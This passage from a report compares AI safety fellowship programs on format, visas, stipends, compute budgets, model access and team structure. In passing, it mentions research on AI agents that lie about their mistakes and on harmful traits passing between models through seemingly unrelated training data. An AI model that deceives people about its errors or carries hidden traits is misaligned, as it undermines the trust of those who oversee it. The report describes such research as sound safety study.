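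Residents face more regular checks than extension fellows did in 2024. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, they submit evidence of progress after each block of research, typically every 12 weeks, and advisors may recommend whether support should continue. Incubation applicants must also state in advance what evidence would make them change or stop the project. These rules address one risk of long funding, which is that nobody has to decide when a project has failed. After the Residency, MATS provides another four to eight weeks of light support.

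Bridge is partly for MATS alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab, a difficulty MATS also found among its spring 2024 fellows. Hiring cycles and visas delay capable people, and a well-paid research post is better than unemployment. But someone could now spend 12 weeks in the fellowship, a year on an extension and two years in the Residency before taking a job outside MATS. That is more than three years, about the length of a British PhD.

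The first residents will start in early 2027, so nobody knows yet how many will move on to other work. MATS has made that easier to study by asking every applicant what they would do without a place, as it describes in *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*. If it contacts rejected applicants a year later, it can find out how many did what they expected and how many found a safety job anyway.

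## In person or remote, and who can travel

Most full-time AI safety fellowships bring their fellows to Berkeley or London. Some make exceptions, though Constellation considers remote work for Astra only "in rare cases". Whether a program meets in person affects both what fellows get out of it and who can attend, because an in-person program in California is open only to people who are allowed to enter the US.

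### The case for gathering fellows

Researchers often help each other in unplanned conversations. A fellow whose code won't run can ask the person at the next desk, while a remote fellow has to decide that the problem is worth a message or a call, and may spend a day stuck on it first. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes day-to-day contact with the cohort and with others in the field as a core part of the program.

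Berkeley and London also have many potential employers and collaborators. LASR Labs and Pivotal share their London office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), with Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behavior. In Berkeley, MATS held a career fair with 12 organizations for its winter 2023-24 fellows and invited local researchers to their final talks. Fellows who moved to London for the extension that spring visited Google DeepMind's offices and could pitch their projects to its safety researchers.

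A large cohort can outnumber its hosts, though. Rocket and colleagues report that some winter fellows were dissatisfied with a lunch and a dinner for the staff of two Berkeley research offices because there were too many MATS fellows per staff member. Fellows still rated the dinner about a point higher than the previous cohort had rated theirs, which MATS held in its own office and where the ratio was worse.

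### The case for remote work

Remote programs save the organizer the cost of housing and flights. They also suit people who care for children or parents, or whose employer won't give them three months off. A mentor in Toronto or Singapore can take part without moving.

Living near employers is also less useful to a fellow who can't legally work for them. In the survey MATS ran at the end of its spring 2024 extension, between 30% and 50% of the 16 respondents raised concerns about visas or geography. They mentioned difficulty getting US visas, the shortage of jobs outside the San Francisco area, and the lack of a local research community in countries such as India. A fellow who has to return to Bangalore after 12 weeks in Berkeley can stay in touch with the people they met, but no longer has lunch or shares an office with them.

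### What happened to contacts and collaborators

At the beginning and end of the winter 2023-24 program, MATS asked fellows how many AI safety professionals they would feel able to ask for half an hour of career advice, and how many people they knew who could plausibly work with them on a research project. The median increase was five on each question.

That is useful but not enormous after ten weeks around 60 other fellows, especially since the counts could include them. Some people's counts fell, probably because they couldn't see their earlier answers and made a different rough guess the second time.

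Remote fellows reported smaller increases, which Rocket and colleagues took as a sign that the networking events had helped. That's plausible, but only five of the 63 fellows were fully remote. If location made no difference, each of the five would have had about an even chance of gaining less than the median fellow, and at least four of them would have fallen below the median 19% of the time. Rocket and colleagues don't give the remote fellows' figures or say how many answered, so we can't tell whether the gap was even that clear.

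The five probably differed from the others in more than location. Someone who stays home to look after a child would have less time to meet people even in Berkeley. A fellow who already knows many people in the field may see little reason to travel, and has fewer new people left to meet. The program's dinners and career fair also took place in Berkeley, so the five fellows' experience is weak evidence about programs like SPAR, where everybody is remote and the organizers can plan for it.

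A fairer comparison would need many more remote fellows, and they would have to be remote for reasons unrelated to their contacts or their free time. Visa refusals might come close to meeting that second condition. MATS could compare fellows who wanted to come to Berkeley but couldn't get a visa with fellows from the same countries who could. Finding enough such fellows would take several cohorts.

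Fellows' opinions of the program's parts are slightly more informative. About 31% of all fellows chose their peers as the most valuable part, which is half of those who didn't choose mentorship. The median fellow thought the office provided a significant portion of the program's value, but that other connections, including those with people outside MATS, provided only a small portion.

This is stronger evidence for gathering fellows in one place than for choosing Berkeley as that place. An organizer might get most of the benefit in a cheaper city where visas are easier to get. The main reason for doubt is that a median doesn't reflect rare events, and one conversation that leads to a job could be worth more than all the other dinners combined.

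A shared office doesn't guarantee a close group either. PIBBSS moved its 2024 fellowship to LISA for three months and opened it with a retreat. One fellow called working there "definitely an improvement over working from home", but the organizers listed cohort cohesion among the things they needed to improve.

Some fellows who could work from an office also choose not to. Rocket and colleagues expected 56% of fellows to work from LISA during the spring 2024 extension, but fewer than half did. According to MATS, 58% of those who signed up for LISA worked there regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% hardly came at all. Some of the remote fellows already lived in the US and preferred not to work from the Berkeley office. All the fellows had got to know their cohort before the extension, so a shared office may matter more in the first ten weeks than afterwards.

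### Living and working on one site

Most of the winter fellows had both housing and office space at Lighthaven. Rocket and colleagues had worried that this would hurt fellows' work-life balance. At the end of the program, 44 fellows said the balance felt appropriate, eight said they had worked too much, and four said they hadn't worked enough. MATS also asked whether Lighthaven, a former inn, was too informal. Forty-seven fellows thought the mix of cozy and professional was right, eight wanted a more professional office, and one wanted a cozier one.

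Individual comments were mostly warm. One fellow was sad to leave because they thought no future workplace would compare. Another liked having people around all the time but sometimes found it "a little bit much". However, these fellows had all agreed to the arrangement, and someone with a partner and two children might not have.

Mentors had more complaints. One had to meet fellows on a couch in a public area, without a table, because there weren't enough meeting rooms. Another got less done than at places like Constellation, probably because people interrupted more often. A third found Lighthaven "good for informal interactions; not great for work".

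These complaints show that chance meetings also interrupt people. Private rooms would solve much of the problem, and Rocket and colleagues said they would have provided them if the mentors had asked during the program.

### How immigration rules shape programs

MATS said it based its spring 2024 extension in London partly because of immigration rules. Fellows could get a visa to do independent research there for up to six months, while the US typically limited visits to three. This was the organizers' summary, not official guidance, and the three-month limit doesn't apply to every US visa. Fellows on a J-1, for example, can stay longer. MATS now pays for J-1 visas for fellows who need them, and Constellation supports J-1 visas for the five months of Astra.

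According to *State Department Moves to Tighten Rules Governing J-1 Exchange Visas* (Hayek, 2026), a sponsor must end the program of a J-1 visitor who stops doing the authorized activity, and the visitor must then leave the country without the usual 30-day grace period. Quitting a fellowship partway through is therefore a much bigger decision for a J-1 holder than for an American. In July 2026 the State Department proposed giving itself the power to end a visitor's program and defining "unauthorized employment". The definition could affect fellows who do paid work on the side.

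The US also made two larger changes in 2026, one of which was to expand its travel ban. According to the American Institute of Physics, the ban covered 19 countries from June 2025 and 20 more from January 1, 2026, with no end date. Some countries are under a full ban. Citizens of others can't enter as immigrants or on visitor, student or exchange visas, and the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026* lists Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania and Zimbabwe in this group. A program can't get around the ban by paying for a J-1 exchange visa.

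The other change limits how long students and exchange visitors may stay. They could previously stay for as long as their program lasted, but *US Ends Duration of Status for Student, Journalist Visas* (2026) reports a final rule that sets fixed periods of up to four years, after which they have to apply to the immigration service for more time. The rule was due to take effect in mid-September.

Fellowships are all far shorter than four years, so the cap itself will rarely matter. But a fellow whose permission covers only a 12-week core phase may now need to apply to the immigration service before staying in Berkeley for an extension. The rule could also affect foreign PhD students at American universities, some of whom need more than four years to finish. Constellation accepts such students on Astra if their university approves and they have work permission for either "curricular" training,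 which forms part of a degree, or "optional" training in their field.

LASR Labs uses the UK's Government Authorised Exchange visa route, which is for people who come temporarily for work experience, training or research through an approved scheme. Under the current Home Office guidance, *Sponsor a Government Authorised Exchange worker* (2026), visa holders can stay for up to 12 months on a work experience scheme or two years on a research scheme, and can bring an eligible partner and children. LASR's program lasts 13 weeks, well within either limit.

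The route also suits a fellowship because a fellow's place is usually *supernumerary*, meaning that it is additional to the organization's normal staff and doesn't fill a vacancy. The previous edition of the guidance, *Workers and Temporary Workers* (2025), requires this of each role.

Other programs can't simply copy LASR, because the Home Office doesn't normally let a single employer sponsor people on this route. An approved body has to run the scheme, act as sponsor, and place people with a host organization. A new scheme needs the backing of a government department and a compelling case that no existing scheme will do. A small fellowship would therefore need to find a sponsor whose scheme already covers its work. This may help explain why MATS, which has an office in London, offers no visa support there.

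Anthropic's fellows must have the right to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada, or get it on their own, and must live in that country during the program. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, although it does for employees.

Visas also limit other choices. Astra, for example, accepts curricular training only if it is full-time. The admissions calendar determines how long fellows have to get a visa and travel. MATS planned to send offers for its January 2027 cohort in early to mid-November, which leaves nine to eleven weeks. LASR's fellows have six to ten weeks. A program that wants people from many countries should probably choose them earlier, even if its mentors would rather decide late.

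### Ruth's options

Suppose that Ruth, the imaginary applicant with a job in payments, is a Nigerian citizen living in Lagos. She has no right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. These are her options at six programs, assuming that each would like to have her:

| Program | What the rules mean for Ruth | Open to her? |
|---|---|---|
| MATS in Berkeley | She would need a J-1 | No, while the ban lasts |
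| MATS in London | She would have to arrange her own visa | Perhaps |
| MATS from home | Her mentor and MATS would have to agree | Perhaps |
| Astra | The ban rules out Berkeley, and the London hub is for people already based in the UK | Only as a rare remote fellow |
| Anthropic | She has no work authorization in any of the three countries | No |
| LASR Labs | LASR supports visas under the exchange route | Yes, if she gets the visa |
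| SPAR | She can work from Lagos | Yes |
| AI Safety Camp | She can work from Lagos | Yes |

For the LASR visa, Ruth would need a certificate of sponsorship and usually at least £1,270 in savings, according to the government's page *Government Authorised Exchange visa (Temporary Work)*. For MATS in London, she might look into a visitor visa. Imperial College London's *2026 call for global researcher short visits in AI in science* covers the £127 visitor visa for foreign researchers who come for four weeks, but Ruth would need to check that the visitor rules also allow a 12-week fellowship with a stipend. In either case, she may need a separate security clearance that the UK requires for some sensitive research subjects.

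So LASR is Ruth's most realistic way to do a full-time fellowship in person. She would have to write a paper in a team there, even if she learns better another way. If she had a passport from a country the ban doesn't cover, MATS and Astra in Berkeley would also be possible, and she could choose between designs. Anthropic's fellowship would still be closed to her.

### Mixed formats

Some programs run two hubs. MATS and Anthropic have workspaces in both Berkeley and London, and Astra has its secondary hub at LISA. A second hub in London can take fellows who can't get into the US, as long as they can get into the UK. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for that cohort, offered London as a fallback for fellows who couldn't enter the US.

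Having two hubs also divides the cohort, and the time difference makes it hard to bring the two groups together. London is usually eight hours ahead of Berkeley, so the London office closes as the Berkeley office opens. A London fellow with a mentor in Berkeley will have many meetings in the evening. An organizer can avoid most of these evening meetings by placing fellows in the same city as their mentor. Being in the same city as their mentor is one of the main reasons MATS fellows choose London.

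Another option is to bring the fellows together and let mentors work remotely. Fellows can then spend time with their peers, which many of them value most after mentorship, and the program isn't limited to mentors who live nearby. The winter fellows' experiences of remote mentoring varied a lot. One said that talking through ideas with a mentor who was in the room "virtually" was a huge benefit. Another had only one meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week toward the end and got almost no help by message, though an equally busy mentor on site might have been no better. Rocket and colleagues add that an on-site research manager can tell a remote mentor how the fellow is getting on.

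The 2025 round of MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers), run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, began with a week in Cambridge in July and continued remotely until late September, at roughly 8 to 15 hours a week. MARS doesn't pay its participants, but Purdue University's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the organizers cover flights, lodging, meals and visa costs for the opening week.

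If participants in a twelve-week program work 40 hours during a single in-person week and 8 to 15 hours in each of the other eleven, they do between a fifth and a third of all their work in person. The week is also well timed, because teams are then deciding what to do and a misunderstanding could set them back a month. An employer or a family can also spare someone for a week much more easily than for a whole summer.

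The weakness is that for the remaining eleven weeks, when most of the experiments fail, participants have no shared office and again have to arrange every conversation. MARS would be a good place to test how much the in-person opening matters, for instance by inviting a random half of its teams to a second week together in August.

The Global Brain Health Institute at the University of California, San Francisco, which runs a fellowship outside AI safety, used to require fellows to relocate for a year. Starting in 2026-27, it is replacing this with a hybrid program that has three separate weeks in person, partly because visa restrictions had kept some people from taking part. Spreading the weeks out lets fellows meet again once they have results to discuss.

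It may be worth holding one of the in-person weeks at the end of a program. PIBBSS cut its closing retreat in 2024 to save money and later decided it had underestimated the value of a clean ending. A remote program with money for two in-person weeks could hold the second during final presentations, when employers have a reason to come.

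## Stipends, living costs, compute and model access

Organizers decide how much of a fellow's living costs to cover in cities such as Berkeley or London, and how much to spend on the compute a project needs. Compute can now be the larger expense. From January 2027, MATS will pay fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month, and those in technical streams can spend up to $16,000 a month on compute.

### Higher pay or more places

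Some good applicants can take part only if a program pays well. An engineer with a mortgage and two children may be a better researcher than a graduate student with few expenses, but only the student can live on a small stipend. Pay also affects how people see a program. One MATS alumnus who would have attended unpaid told Rocket and colleagues that the stipend still signaled "a serious programme that expects to get serious people".

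Lower stipends let a program support more fellows with the same money. They may also select for commitment, since people who mainly want money will go elsewhere. But they also select for people with savings or well-off parents, and an organizer can't tell from an acceptance whether it reflects commitment or financial security.

There is little evidence about how stipend size affects fellows' commitment. After MATS cut its stipend for winter 2023-24, mentors rated how strongly each fellow was motivated to reduce the risks of AI. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows received at least a 6. A 5 meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. MATS staff reported these ratings in a comment on the retrospective but didn't give comparable ones for the better-paid fellows of the previous summer, so the figures don't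 show whether the cut made a difference.

### The survey behind MATS's pay cut

MATS fellows got $40 an hour in summer 2023. Afterwards, MATS asked alumni for the smallest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week (MATS counts a month as four weeks). That average includes the 35% who would have come unpaid. The rest averaged $3,486 a month, or about $22 an hour.

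These figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% named zero and the others averaged $3,486, the overall average should be about $2,270. The difference from the reported average is too small to affect the argument, and the two averages may cover slightly different groups.

MATS and AI Safety Support, the organization that paid the stipends, settled on $30 an hour. That would have satisfied 85% of the alumni, and it was more than comparable academic programs paid. When MATS asked some alumni why they would accept so little, they mentioned savings, other funding and jobs they could go back to, as well as the free housing, office and food. An organizer that doesn't provide housing therefore can't assume its fellows would accept as little.

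Rocket and colleagues estimate that the stipend cut made room for about 18 more fellows, but the increase would be 16 if stipends were the only cost. Over ten 40-hour weeks, a fellow costs $16,000 at the old rate and $12,000 at the new one. Stipends for all 63 winter fellows came to $756,000, which would have paid for 47 fellows at the old rate.

Stipends weren't the only expense, because every fellow also needed a room, meals and a desk. If those cost another $16,000 per fellow, which is a guess, MATS could have supported 55 people at the old stipend rate, and the stipend cut added only eight places.

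A footnote in the retrospective offers a way to reconcile the numbers. Rocket and colleagues point out that the budget isn't strictly fixed, because a lower cost per fellow might encourage people to donate. Under the guess above, donors would have had to give about $320,000 more to create 18 places. A simpler possibility is that AI Safety Support had a separate sum for stipends and MATS could cover everything else, which gives 16 places, close to the 18.

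The cut also looks smaller per fellow than per hour. The eight-week summer program paid each fellow $12,800, and the ten-week winter program paid $12,000. In effect, MATS spent much of the saving from the lower hourly rate on two more weeks. With the same stipend money, it could have paid 78 fellows $30 an hour for eight weeks.

Rocket and colleagues acknowledge the survey's survivorship bias but reply that it would exist at any stipend. The survey is reasonable evidence about the cut but almost useless for working out who would apply if MATS paid more. Someone who would accept $40 but refuse $30 could have attended in summer 2023 and answered the survey, so MATS could estimate how many such people it would lose. People who needed $50 weren't in the survey, but MATS had lost them before the cut.

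Even for the cut, the loss is probably greater than 15%, because alumni already knew the program was worthwhile when they said what stipend they would have accepted, and applicants have to decide without knowing that. Rocket and colleagues had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the lower stipend, but people who stay away for that reason seldom tell the program.

In a cohort of 63, losing 15% would mean replacing about nine people. MATS thought the applicants it narrowly rejected were generally quite talented, so replacing nine typical fellows would do little harm. The loss would matter more if the nine included any of the few exceptional fellows who MATS believes account for most of the program's impact. They might well be included, since people with the best jobs have the most to give up. MATS could check by comparing alumni's answers with their work experience and their mentors'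 ratings.

Paying every fellow the same rate also means overpaying some to keep others. If 35% of the winter fellows would have come unpaid, about $264,000 of the stipend money went to them. MATS couldn't have saved that money by asking applicants for the lowest stipend they would accept, because few would answer honestly if the answer decided their pay. It could pay more to people with children or a lease they can't end, since they can document those costs. Pivotal instead pays senior fellows a third more than other fellows.

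### What programs pay now

MATS has since reversed the cut. According to MATS, its total stipend was still $12,000 for winter 2024-25. For summer 2026 it was $15,000 for 12 weeks. The MATS FAQ now lists $1,600 a week, which is $40 an hour again, though prices have risen since 2023. MATS hasn't published a new survey to explain the raise.

Monthly stipends in program advertisements are easy to misread because some programs use calendar months and others don't. MATS advertised $5,000 a month for autumn 2026, which would be about $1,150 a week in calendar months. Opportunity Desk (2026) lists the total as $12,500 for ten weeks, or $1,250 a week, which implies a four-week month.

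Constellation pays Astra fellows $8,400 a month, or about $1,940 a week. That is over 60% more per week than in winter 2023-24, when it paid $30 an hour, a rate copied from MATS. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for its 2026 cohorts, but its latest call for applicants refers readers to the job description for the current figure. LASR Labs will pay £15,000 for 13 weeks from January 2027. Pivotal's 2026 stipend for nine weeks is £6,000 for a fellow or £8,000 for a senior fellow, according to Häberli and colleagues. SPAR mentees are unpaid.

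Ranking programs by stipend alone is misleading because MATS also provides housing. The last column of this table shows roughly what a fellow who moves for the program has left each week after paying for a room. It assumes rents of $450 a week in Berkeley and £300 in London, and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Program | Stipend per week | Housing | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | $3,850 | None advertised | $3,400 |
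| Astra | $1,940 | None advertised | $1,490 |
| MATS in Berkeley (winter 2027) | $1,600 | Provided | $1,600 |
| LASR Labs (winter 2027) | £1,150 (about $1,500) | None advertised | About $1,110 |
| MATS in Berkeley (autumn 2026) | $1,250 | Provided | $1,250 |
| Pivotal, senior fellow | £890 (about $1,160) | £2,000 toward costs | About $1,050 |
| Pivotal, fellow | £670 (about $870) | £2,000 toward costs | About $770 |

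Astra pays more than MATS's new stipend, but a MATS fellow has more left after rent unless the Astra fellow finds a room for less than about $1,470 a month. Although MATS's autumn stipend was lower than LASR's new one, MATS fellows would still have had more left each week after rent. Anthropic's fellows have the most left, even if they rent a very expensive apartment.

The order would change again for people who don't have to move. Pivotal gives its £2,000 only to fellows who aren't already in London, although those who are also have rent to pay. The AIAF Fellowship, a remote program from the AI Alignment Foundation, pays $12,000 for eight weeks, according to AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026*. That is $1,500 a week, more than most in-person fellows have left after rent, and remote fellows can stay in a cheap city.

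Other benefits make less difference. MATS provides lunch and dinner on weekdays, Pivotal and LASR also provide food, and Astra fellows share daily meals at Constellation. Taxes could matter more. Fellows may owe tax on their stipends, and the amount depends on where they live and what else they earn.

### Cash or a room

Free housing is worth most to a fellow who would otherwise have to rent for 12 weeks in an unfamiliar city. The organizer can book many rooms at once, and the fellow doesn't have to pay a deposit before the first stipend arrives.

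Provided housing is worth much less to someone with a family. A parent who brings two children to Berkeley may need an apartment instead of the room on offer, and one who comes alone still pays for the family's home. Both would probably prefer cash. An organizer that wants experienced applicants could let fellows choose between a room and its cost in cash. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) reports that MATS provides housing in Berkeley and a housing stipend in London, so it already uses both methods, though it doesn't let fellows choose between them within one city.

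The length of the stipend also matters to anyone who quits a job for a fellowship. At current rates, the core phase pays about $19,000 at MATS, $42,000 at Astra and $67,000 at Anthropic. Fellows who can't find work immediately afterward have to live on what remains. At the end of the winter 2023-24 MATS program, fellows named funding as an obstacle to a career in alignment more often than any other obstacle but one, and more of them named it than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggest that fellows worried less at the start because they had just received a grant.

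Fellows who get a MATS extension will have their stipend raised to $7,680 a month, a fifth more than in the core phase. MATS hasn't given a reason for the increase, but fellows can do the extension from elsewhere, so many probably have to pay for their own housing.

### From unpaid work to £15,000 at LASR

LASR's forerunner, an unpaid program that AI Safety Hub ran in 2023, evidently attracted some capable people, including Felix Hofstätter, who is now listed among LASR's supervisors as a researcher at Apollo. But AI Safety Hub didn't get to assess people who stayed away because they couldn't afford to take part without pay.

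LASR is raising its stipend for the 13-week program from £11,000 in summer 2026 (Nawab, 2026) to £15,000 for the next cohort, an increase of 36%. Pivotal has also raised its stipend, which was £5,000 in 2025, according to its *Applications Open*. Neither organizer has published its reason. They may be competing for applicants, or they may have more money and be catching up with rents.

LASR's two 2026 recruitment rounds would make a useful comparison because the program's length, city and team size stayed the same. If LASR published how many people applied in each round, how many had full-time jobs, and how many turned down an offer, other organizers could get a rough idea of how £4,000 affects recruitment. The difference in season and the growing interest in AI safety would still make the comparison imperfect.

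### Whether company pay draws people away

Anthropic pays more than twice MATS's new stipend, so it could plausibly attract people who would otherwise join a nonprofit program. Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of applicants, compared with 3% to 10% at selective full-time programs, according to cleverhack, citing a LessWrong guide from May 2026.

That difference in acceptance rates doesn't show that higher pay attracts more applicants. Anthropic's rate came from just over 2,000 applications, while MATS had about 2,200 for summer 2026 and accepted a larger share because it had more places. Pivotal pays about a quarter of what Anthropic does and typically accepts only about 3% of applicants, so low pay hasn't left it short of them, though higher pay might attract stronger ones.

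The competition would affect nonprofits most when they recruit people who get several offers. Before the winter 2023-24 program, one MATS fellow said that without MATS they would have joined Astra or, failing that, continued with a PhD. Someone like that could easily choose the program that pays most. To measure the effect, MATS and Astra would need to publish how many people declined their offers and where those people went instead.

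Applicants may also choose a company's fellowship for its job prospects or mentors. Anthropic hires more than a third of its fellows, and some mentors are available only through a company. Constellation lists Joe Benton of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI among Astra's mentors, but notes that they take part through fellowships their own companies run jointly with Constellation. An applicant who wants to work with Benton would have a reason to choose Anthropic even if the stipends were equal.

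Whether Anthropic's high pay harms AI safety depends on what its fellows would have done otherwise. The field gains researchers if the pay attracts engineers who would have stayed at a bank, but it gains little and loses some independent work if the pay mostly moves people from Redwood Research's mentors to Anthropic's. A nonprofit can't match $3,850 a week without cutting many fellowship places, so it might do better to offer what Anthropic can't, such as a mentor who is free to criticize the company.

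### How much computing a fellow gets

Compute budgets have grown much faster than stipends. A MATS fellow had $12,000 for compute over the 12-week program in summer 2026, or $1,000 a week. The autumn budget was $2,000 a week, and technical fellows will have up to $4,000 a week from January 2027. The MATS website lists $24,000 for summer 2027, or $2,000 a week, though this may be only the lower of two rates.

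Fellows in Astra's empirical stream and Anthropic's fellows each have about $15,000 a month for compute. Pivotal's allowance is far smaller, at £2,500 or more for the whole program (Häberli and Tilman, 2025, *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*). The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative says it provides up to $10,000 per fellow in credits and rented hardware.

These sums change the tradeoff between paying fellows more and admitting more of them. If a MATS technical fellow spends the full compute budget, the stipend and compute together cost $67,200 over 12 weeks. Cutting the stipend by a quarter, as MATS did in 2023, would save 7% of that, while halving the compute budget would save up to 36%. Organizers who want to admit more fellows should therefore probably first check how much compute fellows actually use.

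Programs disagree about whether people who don't run machine learning experiments need compute. MATS will allow them up to $8,000 a month for it. Constellation advertises a $2,000 travel budget for Astra's strategy and governance fellows and reserves its compute budget for the empirical stream. MATS may expect policy researchers to use AI agents to search documents, analyze data or build forecasts. If agents can do that work well, $8,000 could buy a governance fellow more help than a part-time assistant, but a fellow who mostly interviews officials may have nothing to spend it on.

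### What the money buys

Fellows spend compute budgets in two main ways. They can rent GPUs, the chips that run and train AI models, to work with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Or they can pay a company to use its models through an *API*, which lets a program send text to a model and receive its reply. The company charges by the *token*, a piece of text usually shorter than a word.

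Prices vary by provider and change often. The sums here assume $3 an hour for a high-end GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written for a leading commercial model. In a moderately long test of an AI agent, the model might read 200,000 tokens and write 10,000, which would cost $1.25.

| Budget | Per week | GPUs running nonstop | Or agent tests per week |
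|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, technical (winter 2027) | $4,000 | 8 | 3,200 |
| Astra and Anthropic | About $3,460 | 7 | 2,800 |
| MATS, non-technical (winter 2027) | $2,000 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Pivotal (early 2026) | About $360 | Less than 1 | 290 |

Suppose a fellow wants to know whether AI agents lie about their mistakes. She writes 50 scenarios, tries them on 16 models, and repeats each test ten times because a model's behavior can vary between runs. The 8,000 tests cost $10,000. An Astra or Anthropic fellow could run the study in a month and have $5,000 left. It would cost about three times Pivotal's basic allowance, so a fellow there would have to test fewer models or repeat each scenario less often.

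Longer tasks are expensive. If an agent works on a software project for hours, reading 20 million tokens and writing 500,000, one test costs about $112, so $15,000 pays for only 133 tests. Companies often charge less for text a model has already read, which would lower the cost. Still, a fellow who studies how agents behave over a long project may have to draw conclusions from a few examples.

The cost of working with open models depends more on their size. A model with 70 billion *parameters*, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. It fits on two GPUs, so a fellow can run it and study its internals for $6 an hour. Retraining all of its parameters with a standard method takes about 16 bytes for each, or 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least 14 GPUs. Providers usually rent GPUs in groups of eight, so the fellow would rent 16 for $48 an hour and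 spend $15,000 in 13 days. Many fellows would instead train a small set of added parameters, which needs far less memory.

Fellows can train a model from scratch only if it is small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 420 hours, which costs $1,250. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 4 million GPU hours, which costs about $13 million. A fellow can train several small models on different data and compare them, but can't test whether the result holds for a large model trained from scratch.

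A larger budget doesn't always lead to better research. A fellow with $360 a week has to try an idea on one cheap model first and may find a flaw in the experiment before wasting much money, while a fellow with $4,000 a week can run a flawed experiment 3,000 times. An organizer could release part of the budget at the start and the rest once a small version of the experiment has worked.

Fellows can also look for funding outside the program. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to support safety research on open-weight models. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, enough for about 800 of the $1.25 tests. However, credits can be spent only on one company's services, so the study of 16 models would need credits from several companies or cash.

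### Which models fellows can study

Fellows can't study some questions on any budget, because the work requires access to a company's internal systems, which they can't buy. OpenAI doesn't give its own fellows this access, and Anthropic's fellows mostly work without it.

API access is enough to study how a model behaves. Anthropic's fellows built agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. The agents also discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities. A fellow can do this kind of work by giving a model tools and watching how it uses them. But the model's provider can change or retire it, which may prevent other researchers from repeating the experiment.

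Studying how a model learns usually requires training one. Anthropic's fellows found that a model could pass on a trait through data that seemed unrelated to it. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data. The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A researcher who wants to test whether it affects a particular commercial model would therefore need to train another copy of that model's base, which outsiders can do only if the company sells a service for it.

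Interpretability research has a stricter access requirement because researchers have to see the calculations inside the model. Fellows can do this with open-weight models, and a method that works on one may also work on a company's own models, but fellows usually need a company employee to check whether it does.

AI companies also keep some models to themselves or share them with only a few organizations. A fellow who depends on public access can't test these models, although they may be the ones with the most dangerous abilities. By the time a company releases one, a 12-week fellowship may be over. Fellows can choose questions that don't depend much on having the newest model, or build tests that others can run on it later.

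Established evaluators get closer access to models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards. The evaluators work on site in a secure environment, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. But Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant outside researchers.

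Fellowship organizers are therefore unlikely to get similar access for dozens of people who stay for a few months. Working through a mentor at the company is more realistic. The fellow can develop a method on an open-weight model, and the mentor can try it on a restricted one if the company agrees. The fellow may then learn that the method works but not be allowed to publish the evidence.

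## Working alone or in a team, and who chooses the question

Budgets and model access rule out some questions, and who chooses among the many that remain depends partly on how many people will share the project. A fellow who works alone can choose a question that suits her, while a team of four has to agree on one or accept one that somebody else chose.

### What teams have finished

AI Safety Hub's 2023 program and its successor, LASR Labs, provide the clearest record of what small teams can do. When AI Safety Hub reported on its five teams, three had accepted papers. LASR Labs later reported that four did, with acceptances at workshops and at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All the 2024 teams submitted papers. In 2025, a LASR paper won a best paper award at a workshop of ICML, another major conference.

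That's a good record for people who were mostly new to the field. But LASR requires papers, and each team has an experienced supervisor who might have helped fellows working alone produce papers too. No program has published a comparison of similar fellows working alone and in teams under the same supervisor.

How much a team helps depends on the question. One 2023 team compared 17 ways of specifying a task for an AI system that learns from rewards, to find out whether each could express every task that each of the others could. That makes 272 comparisons, although some answers follow from others. Four people can divide up such a list and check each other's proofs. A lone fellow doing a quarter of the work might have covered eight or nine of the 17.

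A team can also combine experience that one newcomer is unlikely to have. In a 2023 project at AI Safety Camp, participants turned academic research into draft text for the safety standards that will support the European Union's AI Act. Their leader sat on the committee writing those standards and could propose the text there.

Conceptual questions are harder to share. Another team at the same camp set out to study variations of an algorithm for *soft optimization*, which means getting an AI system to pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. According to summaries from AI Safety Camp (2023), the team spent most of its time discussing the foundations and philosophy of agents. The discussion may have been useful, but with six people on the team, each hour of it took six person-hours.

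Teams also help people keep going. An independent researcher interviewed participants in earlier camps for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* and found that they liked working in groups and having some structure to motivate them. Their projects took only about a hundred hours, often alongside other commitments, so it would have been easy to skip a week if nobody was waiting for the results.

### One mentor and four fellows

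Suppose a mentor has four hours a week for four full-time fellows, or 48 hours over a 12-week program. Suppose also that the mentor needs six hours to help turn an idea into a workable question. The fellows could work alone, in pairs, or all together:

| | Four solo projects | Two pairs | One team of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows' hours per project | 480 | 960 | 1,920 |
| Mentor's hours per project | 12 | 24 | 48 |
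| Mentor's hours per project after scoping | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Mentor's total hours after scoping | 24 | 36 | 42 |

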